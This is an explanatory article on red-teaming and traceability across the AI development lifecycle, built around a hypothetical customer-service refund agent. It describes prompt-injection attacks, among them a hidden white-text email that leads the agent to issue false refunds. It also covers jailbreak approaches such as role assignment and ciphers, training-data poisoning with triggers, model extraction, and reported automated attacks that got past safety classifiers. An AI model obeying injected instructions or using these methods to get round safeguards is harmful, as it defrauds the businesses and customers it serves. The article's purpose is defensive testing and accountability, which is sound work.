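# Red-teaming and traceability as safeguards across the AI development lifecycle

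## The AI lifecycle and the two safeguards

Red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and search for ways an AI system can fail or be misused. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time, and who was responsible for them. It depends on records of what an organisation built, tested, changed and approved. Both safeguards apply across the AI lifecycle, which runs from the first proposal for a system until its owner switches it off.

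Red-teaming is much older than AI. Nineteenth-century Prussian officers trained on Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) traces the US military's formal use of the term to the 1960s. Computer security specialists adopted the practice under the name "tiger team". In 1972 and 1973 a US Air Force group attacked Multics, an operating system the Air Force was considering for secret and top secret work. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) concluded that Multics was not certifiably secure, and cautioned that a tiger team can show that weaknesses exist but cannot prove that there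 are none. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended red-teaming for AI more than four years before ChatGPT appeared, after which the practice spread quickly. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes how over 2,000 volunteers at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference tried to prompt large language models into producing harmful content. In October 2023 a US executive order, which the next administration rescinded, called on developers of the riskiest models to share their red-team results. Specialists still do not agree on what the term "red-teaming" covers.

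### The model and the system built round it

For example, a 12-person software firm that sells its products online might buy access to a language model from a large AI company and build a customer-service assistant on it to help with email. The assistant reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and can issue refunds of up to €100 without approval. Because it acts through tools as well as producing text, it is an agent. Its users are the customers who write to the support mailbox and the two support staff who handle larger claims and anything the assistant cannot settle. The firm owns the assistant and has made its operations manager the named owner, so she approves changes to it and is accountable for what it does.

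The firm bought a model, but its customers deal with a system. The difference between the two has proved hard to define. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of a system and 43 of a model, and many of the 43 defined a model only by its relation to a system.

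Their own definitions cover only AI based on neural networks and are simple enough to use. A model consists of trained parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts) and the architecture that determines how a computer applies them to an input. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other parts. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, which they quote, a model likewise needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The refund assistant divides as follows under these definitions.

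| Component | In the refund assistant | Model or system | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters and architecture | The language model, which the firm reaches over the internet | Model | The AI company |
| System prompt | Standing instructions on tone and refund rules | System | The firm |
| Retrieved data | Order records and the current refund policy | System | The firm |
| Settings | Temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words | System | The firm |
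| Tools | Order look-up and a refund function | System | The firm |
| Filter | A rule that blocks replies containing card numbers | System | The firm |
| Interface | The support mailbox | System | The firm |

Filters are hard to classify as part of the model or separate from it. The firm's rule about card numbers contains no trained parameters, but a classifier trained to spot abusive emails does, and Sun and colleagues allow that such a filter may count as part of a model. Fine-tuning (further training on a buyer's own examples) also changes the model, even when the buyer does it. Sellers often bundle a bare model with their own safety filters and system prompt and call the whole package a "model", so the firm may be relying on safeguards that it did not write and cannot inspect.

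The boundary matters for testing because a system can do things that its model cannot. A model that accepts a false complaint in a bare chat window can only write that a refund is on its way, but the same model with the refund tool attached sends money. The boundary also matters for records, because anyone at the firm with access to the system prompt can change the assistant's behaviour in a few minutes, and a record that gives only the model's name would not show the change.

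### From inception to retirement

Lists of lifecycle stages vary. The Australian Government's *AI system lifecycle* has three (discover, operate and retire). ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, has five phases. Majumdar and colleagues use seven: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. The advantage of the seven-stage list is that it treats inception and data as separate stages, while the shorter lists fold them into others.

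At inception, someone proposes a system and someone else approves it. Majumdar and colleagues object that many AI companies red-team only what they have already built. They want red-teaming to begin at inception, with questions instead of attacks: whether the problem needs AI at all, who might exploit the result, and what the system must never do. For the firm, a web form with fixed refund rules might do most of the job. If the firm still chooses AI, it should write down its reasons and its prohibitions (such as "never refund an order that does not exist") so that testers can later check the system against them. ETSI likewise requires a documented assessment that covers the business need and the security risks together.

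At the design stage, the firm decides on the system's architecture and permissions. For example, it can put the €100 limit in the system prompt, as an instruction to the model, or in the refund tool, as ordinary code that rejects any larger sum. An attacker who persuades the model to ignore its instructions can get past the limit in the prompt but not the one in the code. Under ETSI's standard, an AI system should have only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, so the assistant should be able to read orders but not edit them. The firm also has to decide what the assistant will log. Majumdar and colleagues advise building in the means of monitoring from the start rather than adding them to a running service.

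The data stage covers the model's training data and the firm's own data. The AI company chose the training data, and the firm will probably never see it. Somebody may have poisoned that data by planting examples meant to influence the model's later behaviour. ETSI observes that poisoning is likely to be discovered after training, if at all, and therefore requires developers to document where public training data came from. It recommends that they record at least the source and the date and time of collection. The firm's own data consists of a refund policy, an order database and a batch of old emails for testing the assistant. It also needs care, because an out-of-date refund policy can cause wrong refunds even without an attacker.

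During development, the AI company trains the model, and the firm writes the system prompt, connects the tools and adds its filter. Majumdar and colleagues single out third-party software libraries and the connections between AI components and existing systems as weak points. The refund assistant has such connections to the mailbox, the order database and the payment system. The number of versions also starts to grow at this stage. A small team may try a dozen prompts in a week, and unless each has a number or a date, nobody will remember which one passed which test.

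Once deployed, the assistant serves real customers, who tend to behave in ways its builders did not foresee. The firm might start with a small share of incoming email and keep the ability to return to the previous version.

Maintenance then lasts as long as the service does. During that time, the refund policy changes, somebody rewords the prompt, the AI company releases a new version of the model, and customers begin to write about products that did not exist when the firm did its testing. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. A change during maintenance can return the firm to an earlier stage. For example, raising the refund limit to €200 in the second year is a design decision.

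At retirement, the firm closes the service, revokes the assistant's access to the payment system and deletes customer data. It should still keep some records, because the law may require it to and because, as Majumdar and colleagues point out, a history of past failures is useful to whoever builds the successor.

### Who is responsible for what

Three roles cover all these stages. The model developer trains the model. The system builder turns it into a product by adding instructions, data, tools and safeguards. The deployer uses the product in its own work. In the example, the large AI company is the model developer, and the 12-person firm is both system builder and deployer. If the firm sold its assistant to an online shoe shop, the shop would become the deployer.

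Official documents divide the roles slightly differently. The *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry have separate parts for the AI developer, the AI provider and the AI business user, which is close to the division used here. ETSI's "Developer" is anyone who creates or adapts a model or a system, and its "System Operator" is anyone who embeds or deploys one, so the firm is both. The EU AI Act uses "provider" for anyone who places an AI system or model on the market, or puts it into service, under their own name, so the provider can be the firm as well as the AI company.

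Each role sees and controls only part of the lifecycle, so ETSI divides the duties among the roles. Developers must test what they release and should pass their findings on to operators. Operators must run their own tests before deployment, with the developers' support, and must log system and user actions once the service is live. Anyone who intends to use a released model must rerun evaluations on it. ETSI also recommends that developers log changes to system prompts. A large company can assign these duties to different departments. The firm carries out both the developers' and the operators' duties with 12 people, none of whom is a professional software tester. Gillespie and colleagues note that smaller companies in this position may turn to outside testing services.

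When something goes wrong, a court may have to decide who controlled which part. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that system-level components had elicited the behaviour. A court can only reach such a finding if someone can establish what those components were at the time. A different problem arose in Italy in 2023, when the data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had collected to train the underlying model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, which changed the system, but the data may well have remained embedded in the model.

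NIST, the US standards institute, warns in its Playbook on AI risk management that a lack of clear information about responsibilities and chains of command limits how well an organisation can manage risk. One remedy it suggests is an inventory of AI systems that includes documentation, incident response plans, and the names and contact details of the people concerned. Staff can then quickly check, for example, when the organisation last updated a given model. For the firm, the inventory might be a single page with the operations manager's name at the top.

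### A fault without a version, and a record without an attack

Suppose that in March one of the firm's programmers poses as a dishonest customer. He sends the assistant an email that says, in white text on a white background, that a manager has already approved the refund. This is a prompt injection, text that a model finds in the material it is reading and wrongly treats as an instruction. The assistant refunds €90 for an order that nobody placed. The programmer posts a screenshot in the office chat and goes back to his other work.

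Three weeks later a colleague sends the same email and the attack fails. By then two people have edited the system prompt and the AI company has updated the model. Nobody can tell which change stopped the attack, or whether any of them did, since a language model can respond differently to the same text each time. Nobody can tell how many real refunds the assistant issued while it was vulnerable, either. If somebody restores an older prompt in May, the fault may return, and the firm has no test that would catch it.

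Suppose instead that the firm keeps excellent records and does no red-teaming. It records the version number of every prompt and who approved it, and it logs every email and refund. One Friday a customer discovers the white-text trick and shares it on a forum. By Monday the assistant has issued 300 false refunds averaging €80, a loss of €24,000. The firm can establish from its records within an hour which version was running, which payments to contest and when the operations manager approved the release. This information is useful, but it comes after the money has gone. The manager had approved the release based on tests with ordinary emails from honest customers. Those tests could not have exposed the weakness, however fully the firm documented them, because nobody was looking for it.

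The records need testing as well. Karger and Schell listed modifying audit trails among the procedural vulnerabilities of Multics, and an attacker who can obtain false refunds from the assistant has an obvious reason to alter the refund log. A red team at the firm should try to alter it too.

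## What counts as red-teaming

The narrowest common definition of red-teaming covers only what a model writes. Testers receive a list of things the model should not do and prompt it repeatedly, changing their approach each time, to try to make it do one of them. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, says this is what many people now mean by an AI red team. A team using this definition at the 12-person firm would try to make the language model insult a customer or explain how to forge a receipt, but would have no reason to look at the refund tool.

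The US executive order of October 2023 used a wider definition, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Its examples ranged from discriminatory outputs to misuse of the whole system. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* objects that the order did not specify which flaws testers should look for, who besides the developers should take part, or how to document the results. *AI Red Teaming*, by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines the practice as third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security. Read literally, this definition excludes testing by an AI company's own red team or programmers.

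Majumdar and colleagues argue for the broadest definition. They see red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that is open to managers and lawyers as well as engineers, and that extends to a company's governance and the assumptions behind a design. They divide it into a macro level, which covers the system over its whole life, including the decision to build it, and a micro level, which covers the model. They complain that most current practice stays at the micro level.

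Part of the case for defining red-teaming broadly is historical. After the surprise of the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra ("the opposite side") to challenge prevailing assumptions, and a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth later taught officers to do the same. The history also supports the narrower sense of breaking into systems, which is what the Air Force team that attacked Multics was trying to do. The practical argument for the broad definition is stronger, because prompting an AI system can't reveal that a web form would have done the job better. But the broad definition also covers almost any critical meeting, so a company can announce that it has red-teamed a product after only discussing it.

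### Standards work since 2024

CSET's account draws on a workshop it held in December 2024 with people from universities, government and companies. The participants generally agreed that AI red-teaming involves adversarial methods, though CSET notes in a footnote that some red-teamers dispute even this. The participants also acknowledged that the field had no best practices.

Small teams no longer have to invent their own red-teaming method, because OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, published a manual in October 2026, although no one is required to use it. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) sets out a full procedure for testing generative AI models, applications and agents. Its eight phases are planning, reconnaissance, mapping the places where an attacker could reach the system, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust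 (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes a last phase in which testers turn successful attacks into regression tests.

The formal standard will take longer. In April 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a project to write a technical specification on red-teaming. The planned scope of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (2025) covers definitions and terminology, planning, reporting, and use across the lifecycle. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), still lists it as a work item rather than a published document. A related draft on text-generating systems, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, already builds on the unfinished Part 7.

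Practitioners now have a published procedure for red-teaming but no settled definition of it, and researchers still criticize the term. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red-teaming, finds that the discipline lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) confines its detailed argument to jailbreaking because the term "red-teaming" has become so broad. Jailbreaking means using inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse.

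### Neighbouring practices

People often use the term "red-teaming" for several other ways of looking for faults in AI systems. These differ in who chooses the inputs, how much the organisers decide before the work starts, and what the client receives at the end.

| Practice | Who chooses the inputs | Criteria fixed beforehand? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Testers, who adapt them to the system's responses | The harms that count, but not the routes to them | Findings that others can repeat |
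| Benchmark evaluation | The benchmark's designers, who give every system the same ones | Yes, including the scoring rule | A score |
| Penetration testing | Security specialists, within an agreed scope | Mostly: the aim is unauthorised access or control | A report of exploitable weaknesses |
| Audit | An auditor, who selects records and practices to examine | Yes: a law, standard or policy | A judgement on conformity |
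| Bug bounty | Any outsider who chooses to take part | Rules set which flaws earn a payment | Separate reports from many people |
| Pre-mortem | Nobody: participants imagine that the project has failed | No | A list of possible causes |

Red-teaming is hardest to distinguish from penetration testing, because AI companies borrowed the term "red-teaming" from computer security, where the two practices overlap. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, red-teaming models an attacker and maps a system's weaknesses from that attacker's point of view, while penetration testers actively try to find vulnerabilities in a computer system. At the firm, a penetration tester would probably start with the order database and the staff passwords. A red team playing a dishonest customer might never touch either, because that customer only needs to persuade the assistant.

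Confusing red-teaming with an audit does more damage. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* repeats a warning from earlier security writers that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may reduce how much people share about possible vulnerabilities. An operations manager who expects a pass or fail result has a reason not to mention the part of the system that worries her most.

AI has close equivalents to bug bounties. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes contests in which participants develop new attacks on models and their defences. Majumdar and colleagues propose a standing system for outsiders to report flaws, with standard templates, centres that route each report to the organisations concerned, and legal protection for people who test in good faith. They also recommend pre-mortems before model development begins,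 as part of a larger effort that includes red-teaming.

### Four hard cases

The working definition of red-teaming so far is that testers act as adversaries and search for failures. Some borderline activities show where that definition holds and what it leaves out.

Suppose the firm downloads 500 known jailbreaks and runs them against the assistant every night. Somebody found those attacks by red-teaming, but the nightly run is not red-teaming, because it sends the same inputs whatever the assistant replies and does not search for anything. It is a benchmark evaluation, or a regression test if the firm built the attacks from its own earlier findings. A program that reads each refusal and rewrites its next attack accordingly does count, because it is searching and the definition allows for programs as well as people. *Comparison requires valid measurement* notes that automated methods blur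 the line between red-teaming and safety benchmarking. It also cites the AI company Anthropic's view of red-teaming as a qualitative activity that can precede automated, quantitative tests.

A developer who attacks her own product for an afternoon can be red-teaming, despite CISA's insistence on third parties, if she prepares a threat model and keeps notes. A threat model is a written statement of who might attack, with what access and effort, and what harm would count. The programmer who sent the white-text email in March acted as an adversary and found a real fault, but he had no threat model and kept only a screenshot. An hour of preparation and a page of notes would have made his attempt a small red-team test. A developer's closeness to her own product limits what she is likely to find, but how independent testers should be is a separate question.

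Measuring a dangerous capability is harder to classify. Researchers might ask a model a series of questions about handling pathogens to learn how much it knows. CSET calls this capability elicitation and reports that people often use that term interchangeably with red-teaming. No one is playing an adversary, so it is not red-teaming under the working definition. It becomes red-teaming when the model refuses and the testers try to get round the refusal. To separate elicitation from red-teaming, CSET suggests testing the model both with and without its safeguards. The results without safeguards give an idea of what the model can do, and the difference between the two sets of results gives an idea of how much the safeguards prevent.

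Requiring an adversary excludes failures that need no attacker, such as when an assistant misreads an honest customer's clumsy English and refuses a refund she is owed. The red-teamers in CSET's footnote would count safety tests for such failures as red-teaming. Under the narrower definition, the firm has to remember to look for them separately, through ordinary testing with ordinary users.

Finally, participants in a workshop might attack only the business plan, asking whether automatic refunds will attract fraud or save any money. Majumdar and colleagues would call this red-teaming at the inception stage. The workshop may well be very valuable, but it produces suspicions rather than a test that can be rerun to check whether a repair has worked. "Pre-mortem" or "design review" is a better name for it. If the participants work out how a dishonest customer would proceed, their notes can become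 the threat model for a later test.

### How organisations carry it out

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it. They recruited participants through professional and social networks, then through those participants' contacts. The group included company employees, outside contractors and university researchers, and more than half had under a year's experience. Participants defined red-teaming differently. A contractor described it as simulating hackers to discover security flaws, while a risk management expert compared it to content moderation done in advance.

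The researchers found a workflow of four linked steps: red-teamers hypothesise the risks, design a test strategy, attack the system, and propose ways to reduce the harm. Not every organisation followed all four steps, and findings went missing at each one.

Some harms could not surface because testers looked only for listed keywords. One participant's team of four checked the comments that a social media company's AI system posted under users' messages. Each member took a share of a keyword list, and the team discussed nothing beyond the keywords. Another participant received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. His work fits the definition of red-teaming because he chose the prompts, but it would have missed any harm that had no keyword on the list.

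At the design step, a manager told the same man to use his imagination and avoid strategies already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed those. This left nobody on the red team checking whether the engineers had. Another participant thought that red-teamers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to let that knowledge guide their search for faults, and so ended up testing what was already defended.

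Eleven participants placed red-teaming after the developers had built the software, and four placed it just before public release, when a serious finding means expensive rework. On the fifth day of one exercise, a manager hinted that the red team should let the blue team (the defenders) win to avoid trouble later. Red-teaming lost the most value after an attack had succeeded. In a test of weather prediction software, a red team got into the underlying system and paused the sensors that supplied it. The leadership was furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The testers disabled the monitoring features that their attack required, but the defenders could not repair the flaw in the architecture. Rank probably made such findings easier to dismiss. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers.

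The study can't show how common any of this is, because it draws on seventeen interviews in one country, with participants partly recruited through one another. It also relies on the red-teamers' own accounts, and their managers might tell the weather story differently. But it identifies a mechanism that is probably not unique to China. The later a test takes place, the harder its findings are to act on, and the more reason a manager has to want fewer of them.

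### The charge of security theatre

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* gave this worry its best-known name in 2024, when it concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater", a display of safety that reassures regulators without offering them a concrete solution. Its five authors, led by Michael Feffer of Carnegie Mellon University, examined six public exercises, on Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher, two versions of Claude, and the models at the DEF CON event. Many had loose goals, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour. Testers with little time sometimes kept eliciting the same kind of harm because it was easy. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of the models' failures, and only one to a complete dataset, of 38,961 attacks.

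Their charge is more limited than the phrase suggests. They relied on what companies had disclosed, and they accept that companies may test effectively in private. Their evidence therefore shows that outsiders could not tell a thorough exercise from an empty one. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) goes further, arguing that when companies announce red-teaming, they acknowledge a danger and present it as already under control. An announcement can do this even when the testing behind it is excellent. The interviews by Ren and colleagues provide better evidence that some of the testing itself is hollow. An engineer at an e-commerce company told them that the company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, since regulators would go after the worst.

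The usual reply is that careless practice is at fault, and that naming goals, disclosing methods and tracking fixes would cure it. Feffer and his co-authors themselves offer much of this remedy in a set of questions for organisers. Before the test, organisers should state the threat model and the level of risk they will accept. They should also record whether the testers' resources resemble a real adversary's. Afterwards, they should record who is responsible for each repair and how anyone will check that it worked. Majumdar and colleagues emphasise the repairs most, and consider red-teaming without them "merely a performative exercise". CSET's workshop participants wanted more transparency, although CSET grants that companies have reasons to withhold some details, including the risk of helping attackers.

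The reply is partly right. With a list of open findings, the managers in the weather case would have had to either leave the flaw on record or sign off on closing it. But the keyword exercises could meet all three conditions. Their goal was specific, a company could easily publish the method, and engineers could tick off each banned word as they blocked it. Yet those exercises left no freedom to look for harms that nobody had listed. The question bank does include a question about why the organisers gave one vulnerability priority over others, and a company that had to answer it in public would find a keyword list hard to defend.

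From here on, red-teaming means structured testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and search for ways a system can fail or be misused. "Structured" means that the testers write a threat model before they begin and record each failure in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. "Search" means that they may change their inputs as they learn. The definition doesn't require fixing the failures, so a company that records its findings and does nothing about them has still done red-teaming, even though this doesn't make its customers safer.

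## How an adversarial test is planned and run

A red-team test starts with a written threat model and ends with a check that the repairs work. Two published procedures cover the steps in between. OWASP's manual has eight phases, and the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) has 15 steps.

| Part of the test | OWASP's phases | The Japanese steps |
|---|---|---|
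| Setting up | Planning | 1–5: approve the test, find money and people, write the plan, prepare the environment, agree whom to alert |
| Studying the target | Reconnaissance; mapping | 6–7: write risk scenarios and attack scenarios |
| Attacking | Exploitation; persistence | 8–10: attack, keep records, restore normal settings |
| Assessing the damage | Impact assessment | 11: analyse the results |
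| Reporting | Reporting | 12–13: the testers' report, then the manager's final report |
| Repairing | Remediation | 14–15: improvement plan, follow-up |

OWASP's phases follow the path of an intruder, who studies the target, breaks in and tries to stay in. NeuralTrust, describing the draft that OWASP opened for comment in July 2026, explains that testers studying a system can, for example, infer which family of models powers it from the way it refuses unsafe requests. The Japanese institute expects testers to ask for much of this information. Its red team collects system diagrams, system prompts, plug-in permissions and details of existing defences before attacking.

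The institute also pays more attention to how the test is organised. Managers approve a proposal and a budget, and contracts with outside testers cover confidentiality and liability. The testers report what they did and found, and the system's manager then writes a second report on what the findings mean for the business. The person who plans the attacks must be independent of that manager.

OWASP gives stronger guidance on what happens after a successful attack. In its persistence phase, testers check whether a compromise outlasts one chat session, for example because the attacker has corrupted an agent's memory. Its remediation phase calls for regression tests and a way to detect each confirmed attack in future. The Japanese institute asks for records good enough for someone to repeat the attack after the repair, but it also accepts a review of settings or documents as a follow-up. The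 12-person firm could not have learned from a document review whether the white-text email still worked.

### Threat model, scope and rules

The Japanese institute develops a threat model in two stages. A risk scenario describes where a threat lies and what damage could follow, such as false refunds issued through the support mailbox. An attack scenario describes how an adversary would cause that damage, including the point of entry, the environment and the combination of techniques.

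The institute suggests writing risk scenarios in a workshop. An attack specialist explains what is possible, technical staff judge how far the damage could spread, and managers estimate the cost to the business. Participants can invent typical users to think of inputs they would otherwise miss. The scenarios have to cover seven concerns: toxic output, misinformation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security and robustness. The team can then focus on the most likely and most damaging attacks, since it cannot try every possible sentence.

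The scope sets out what testers may touch and how far they may go. They might stop once they have shown that an attack is possible, or carry it through to prove that it succeeds. The rules should also specify how many times testers will repeat each attack, what counts as success, when they must stop, and whom they should call if something breaks. A real attacker might strike during the test, so staff need a way to tell real attacks from test ones. If the system depends on a model bought from a supplier, the supplier's terms may limit the number of requests.

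OWASP's *AI security testing*, which is separate from the manual, adds a requirement that testers set minimum coverage in advance. They state which parts of the system they will examine, how thoroughly, and with how many attack inputs, and they later report anything they left out.

### Access and environment

In black-box testing, testers have only the public interface. They know what a customer knows, so they are in much the same position as an outside attacker. However, they may use up a short test learning things that a patient attacker would eventually discover.

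White-box testing gives testers the system's internals, such as its prompts, code and logs. If the organisation trained the model itself or downloaded an open one, they may also have the weights. They can then calculate how small changes to an input affect the output, and use the results to design attacks. Grey-box testing falls between black-box and white-box testing. At the firm, testers could see the system prompt and the refund tool's code, but the AI company's model would remain a black box.

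Testing the live service is the most realistic option, but it can slow the service for customers and set off alarms. If the system learns from its inputs, the attacks may also make it worse. Testing a separate copy avoids these problems, but the results may differ. To reduce this difference, OWASP's testing guidance requires the copy to have the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the production system. Testers should also send their attacks through the production filters instead of directly to the model.

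Before attacking, testers should confirm that each safeguard works under normal conditions. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a safeguard failed under attack or never worked.

### What testers attack at each stage

| Lifecycle stage | Target | Typical attack | On the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception and design | Assumptions | Reasoning about what the design invites | Ask who would profit from automatic refunds |
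| Data | Training data | Poisoning | The firm cannot inspect the AI company's data, but can check who may edit its own |
| Development | Model behaviour | Jailbreaks; direct prompt injection | Try to obtain promises that break the refund policy |
| Deployment | Retrieved content | Indirect prompt injection; altered documents | Place instructions in an email or the policy file |
| Deployment | Tool permissions | Unauthorised actions; altered amounts | Send false requests straight to the refund tool |
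| Maintenance | Updates | Earlier attacks repeated on the new version | Rerun old findings after each change |
| Retirement | Leftover access | Use of old credentials or undeleted data | Try to reach the payment system after closure |

In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the model instructions through its ordinary input. The Japanese institute describes two main approaches. The attacker can give instructions that conflict with the safeguards, for example by assigning the model a role to play, or can put a forbidden request into a form the safeguards do not recognise, such as a cipher or a picture of the words.

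In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions are in material that the system reads later, and the attacker is usually not the current user. To test for it, OWASP recommends first passing a document through the system's real intake process and confirming that a search retrieves it. Testers then check whether the model obeys the instructions inside. If they paste the document directly into the prompt, they don't test intake or retrieval. They should also check whether a search returns documents that the user has no right to see. Returning such a document counts as a failure even if the model declines to repeat the contents.

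Tools need separate tests. Testers bypass the model and send requests to the code that controls a tool, to see whether the code rejects the requests it should.

Testing longer conversations also matters, because a safeguard that holds on the first message may fail by the tenth. Testers can also target human approvers, checking whether urgent language or a flood of requests leads them to approve something a careful reviewer would refuse.

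Red-teaming works less well against poisoned training data. The planted examples may affect the model only when a particular trigger appears, and the Japanese institute accepts that testers can hardly find them unless they already know something about them. Other attacks aim to extract information. An attacker who analyses enough of a model's replies may be able to copy the model or work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. If a bank trained the model on its borrowers' records, the attack could reveal who has taken out a loan.

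### The automated attack loop

Automated red-teaming is a search. Testers provide a goal, a target, a judge and a budget, such as 50 attempts per goal. The program then repeats the following steps:

1. The attacker model reads the goal and the record of earlier attempts, then writes a new input.
2. The program sends the input to the target and captures its reply and any action it takes.
3. The judge scores the result against the goal.
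4. If the score is high enough, the program saves the attempt as a possible finding and stops. Otherwise it adds the attempt and its score to the record and returns to step 1, until the budget runs out.

Scripted scans, which send a fixed list of known attacks, lack this feedback. According to the Japanese institute, they are fast and easy to reproduce. It says AI agents sometimes find routes that experts had not considered, but someone with the right skills has to tune the agents' goals and strategy. The institute suggests starting with a scripted scan and passing the promising results to human experts. The experts then have to weed out many false positives, which are attacks the tool wrongly marked as successful.

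Some false positives come from judging an attack by what the target writes. An assistant may announce a refund that it never issued, or issue one without mentioning it. The firm can best judge these attacks with a simple rule that checks whether a payment has appeared in the test account. No simple pattern identifies every insult or piece of dangerous advice, so testers need another model or a person to judge harmful text.

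The choice of attacker model can greatly change the result of an adversarial test. *DeepSeek vs OpenAI* (Blanco, 2026) describes a test by Humanbound, which develops a red-teaming tool. Humanbound used two models to attack the same customer-support bot, which could issue refunds. Each model made two runs of 97 conversations. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash obtained false refunds in 41 conversations in one run and 50 in the other, while OpenAI's gpt-6-luna obtained them in 7 and 10. The gap between the models was much larger than the variation between runs. A company that had tested the bot with only gpt-6-luna could have badly underestimated its weakness, though a test on one bot can't establish which model is the better attacker in general.

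Automation also makes it easy to record the same finding repeatedly. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger set of attacks may include repeats of the same attack, and reports that training agents on more prompt-injection attacks left them easier to hijack. Testers should therefore group successful attacks by cause before counting the weaknesses they have found.

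### People and programs compared

Anthropic has made one of the most direct comparisons of human and automated red-teaming, using Anvil, an automated system built on its Claude model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* describes the design. Anthropic combined eight challenges from its bounty programmes with three generations of safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, to make 24 tests. All concerned safeguards against biological weapons. The company compared Anvil's results with the best human submissions from programmes held between April and September 2026.

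Anvil found a more serious jailbreak than the best human participant in 23 combinations and equalled the human result in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes had stayed open for weeks or months. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), people in one of those programmes spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

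Anthropic also tested whether Anvil could make a system leak information about a model's reasoning. Anvil needed 435 requests to find the first substantial leak, while human experts needed about 102,200. In cybersecurity tests, it got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours.

These results make it hard to defend a purely manual search when the goal is clear and the program can make hundreds of attempts. They are less informative about choosing the goal, because Anvil and the human participants both received prewritten challenges. The comparison did not measure who would be better at noticing a harm that nobody had listed. Anvil may also have had an advantage because Anthropic built both it and the classifiers, while the bounty participants were outsiders.

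Domain experts can supply some of the missing goals. The Japanese institute recommends involving doctors, nurses, pharmacists and health lawyers in tests of medical systems, because they know which answers would injure a patient or break the law. At the firm, the experts are the two support staff, who know the stories that dishonest customers tell and which odd-looking requests are usually honest.

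Testers who speak other languages may recognise an insult, a threat or a local scam that a literal translation of an English attack list would hide. They can also tell whether the judge has understood a reply, since a misread reply can make a failure look like a pass. The Japanese institute advises including people from a range of cultural backgrounds when a service will reach many kinds of users. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's work with universities, researchers and regional experts through its External Red Team Alliance. Neither source measures how many extra failures such testers find.

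Some red-teaming is distressing, and Gillespie and colleagues draw on the experience of content moderators to warn about its psychological effects. A red-teamer may have to write abusive material as well as read it, and may spend hours thinking like someone who wants to cause harm. Employers can limit those hours, rotate the work, provide counselling and let people refuse particular subjects without penalty. Automation can reduce the exposure, but someone still has to check the worst results.

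### Judging results and rating severity

Two testers can read the same conversation and disagree about whether the model failed, so they need written rules before they start. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the rules used by the data company Scale AI. Graders first decide how harmful the request was without seeing the model's reply, because the reply can make the request seem more or less harmful than it was. They then judge how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm by asking what the user would still have to supply. They score the conversation as a whole because an attacker can split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces.

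The two judgements together give a rating from P0 (critical) to P2 (medium). Providing a working scanner that finds weaknesses in code is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one if they named a target. Scale AI also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. To test for this, it writes four versions of each topic and checks whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

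These categories suit a model that gives advice. For agents, OWASP considers how much the system can do on its own, whether the damage persists or spreads to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. It also tells testers to assume that attackers already know the attack. The remaining risk may be acceptable if an alarm would let staff respond in time, but a severe outcome should not be dismissed merely because it was rare in testing.

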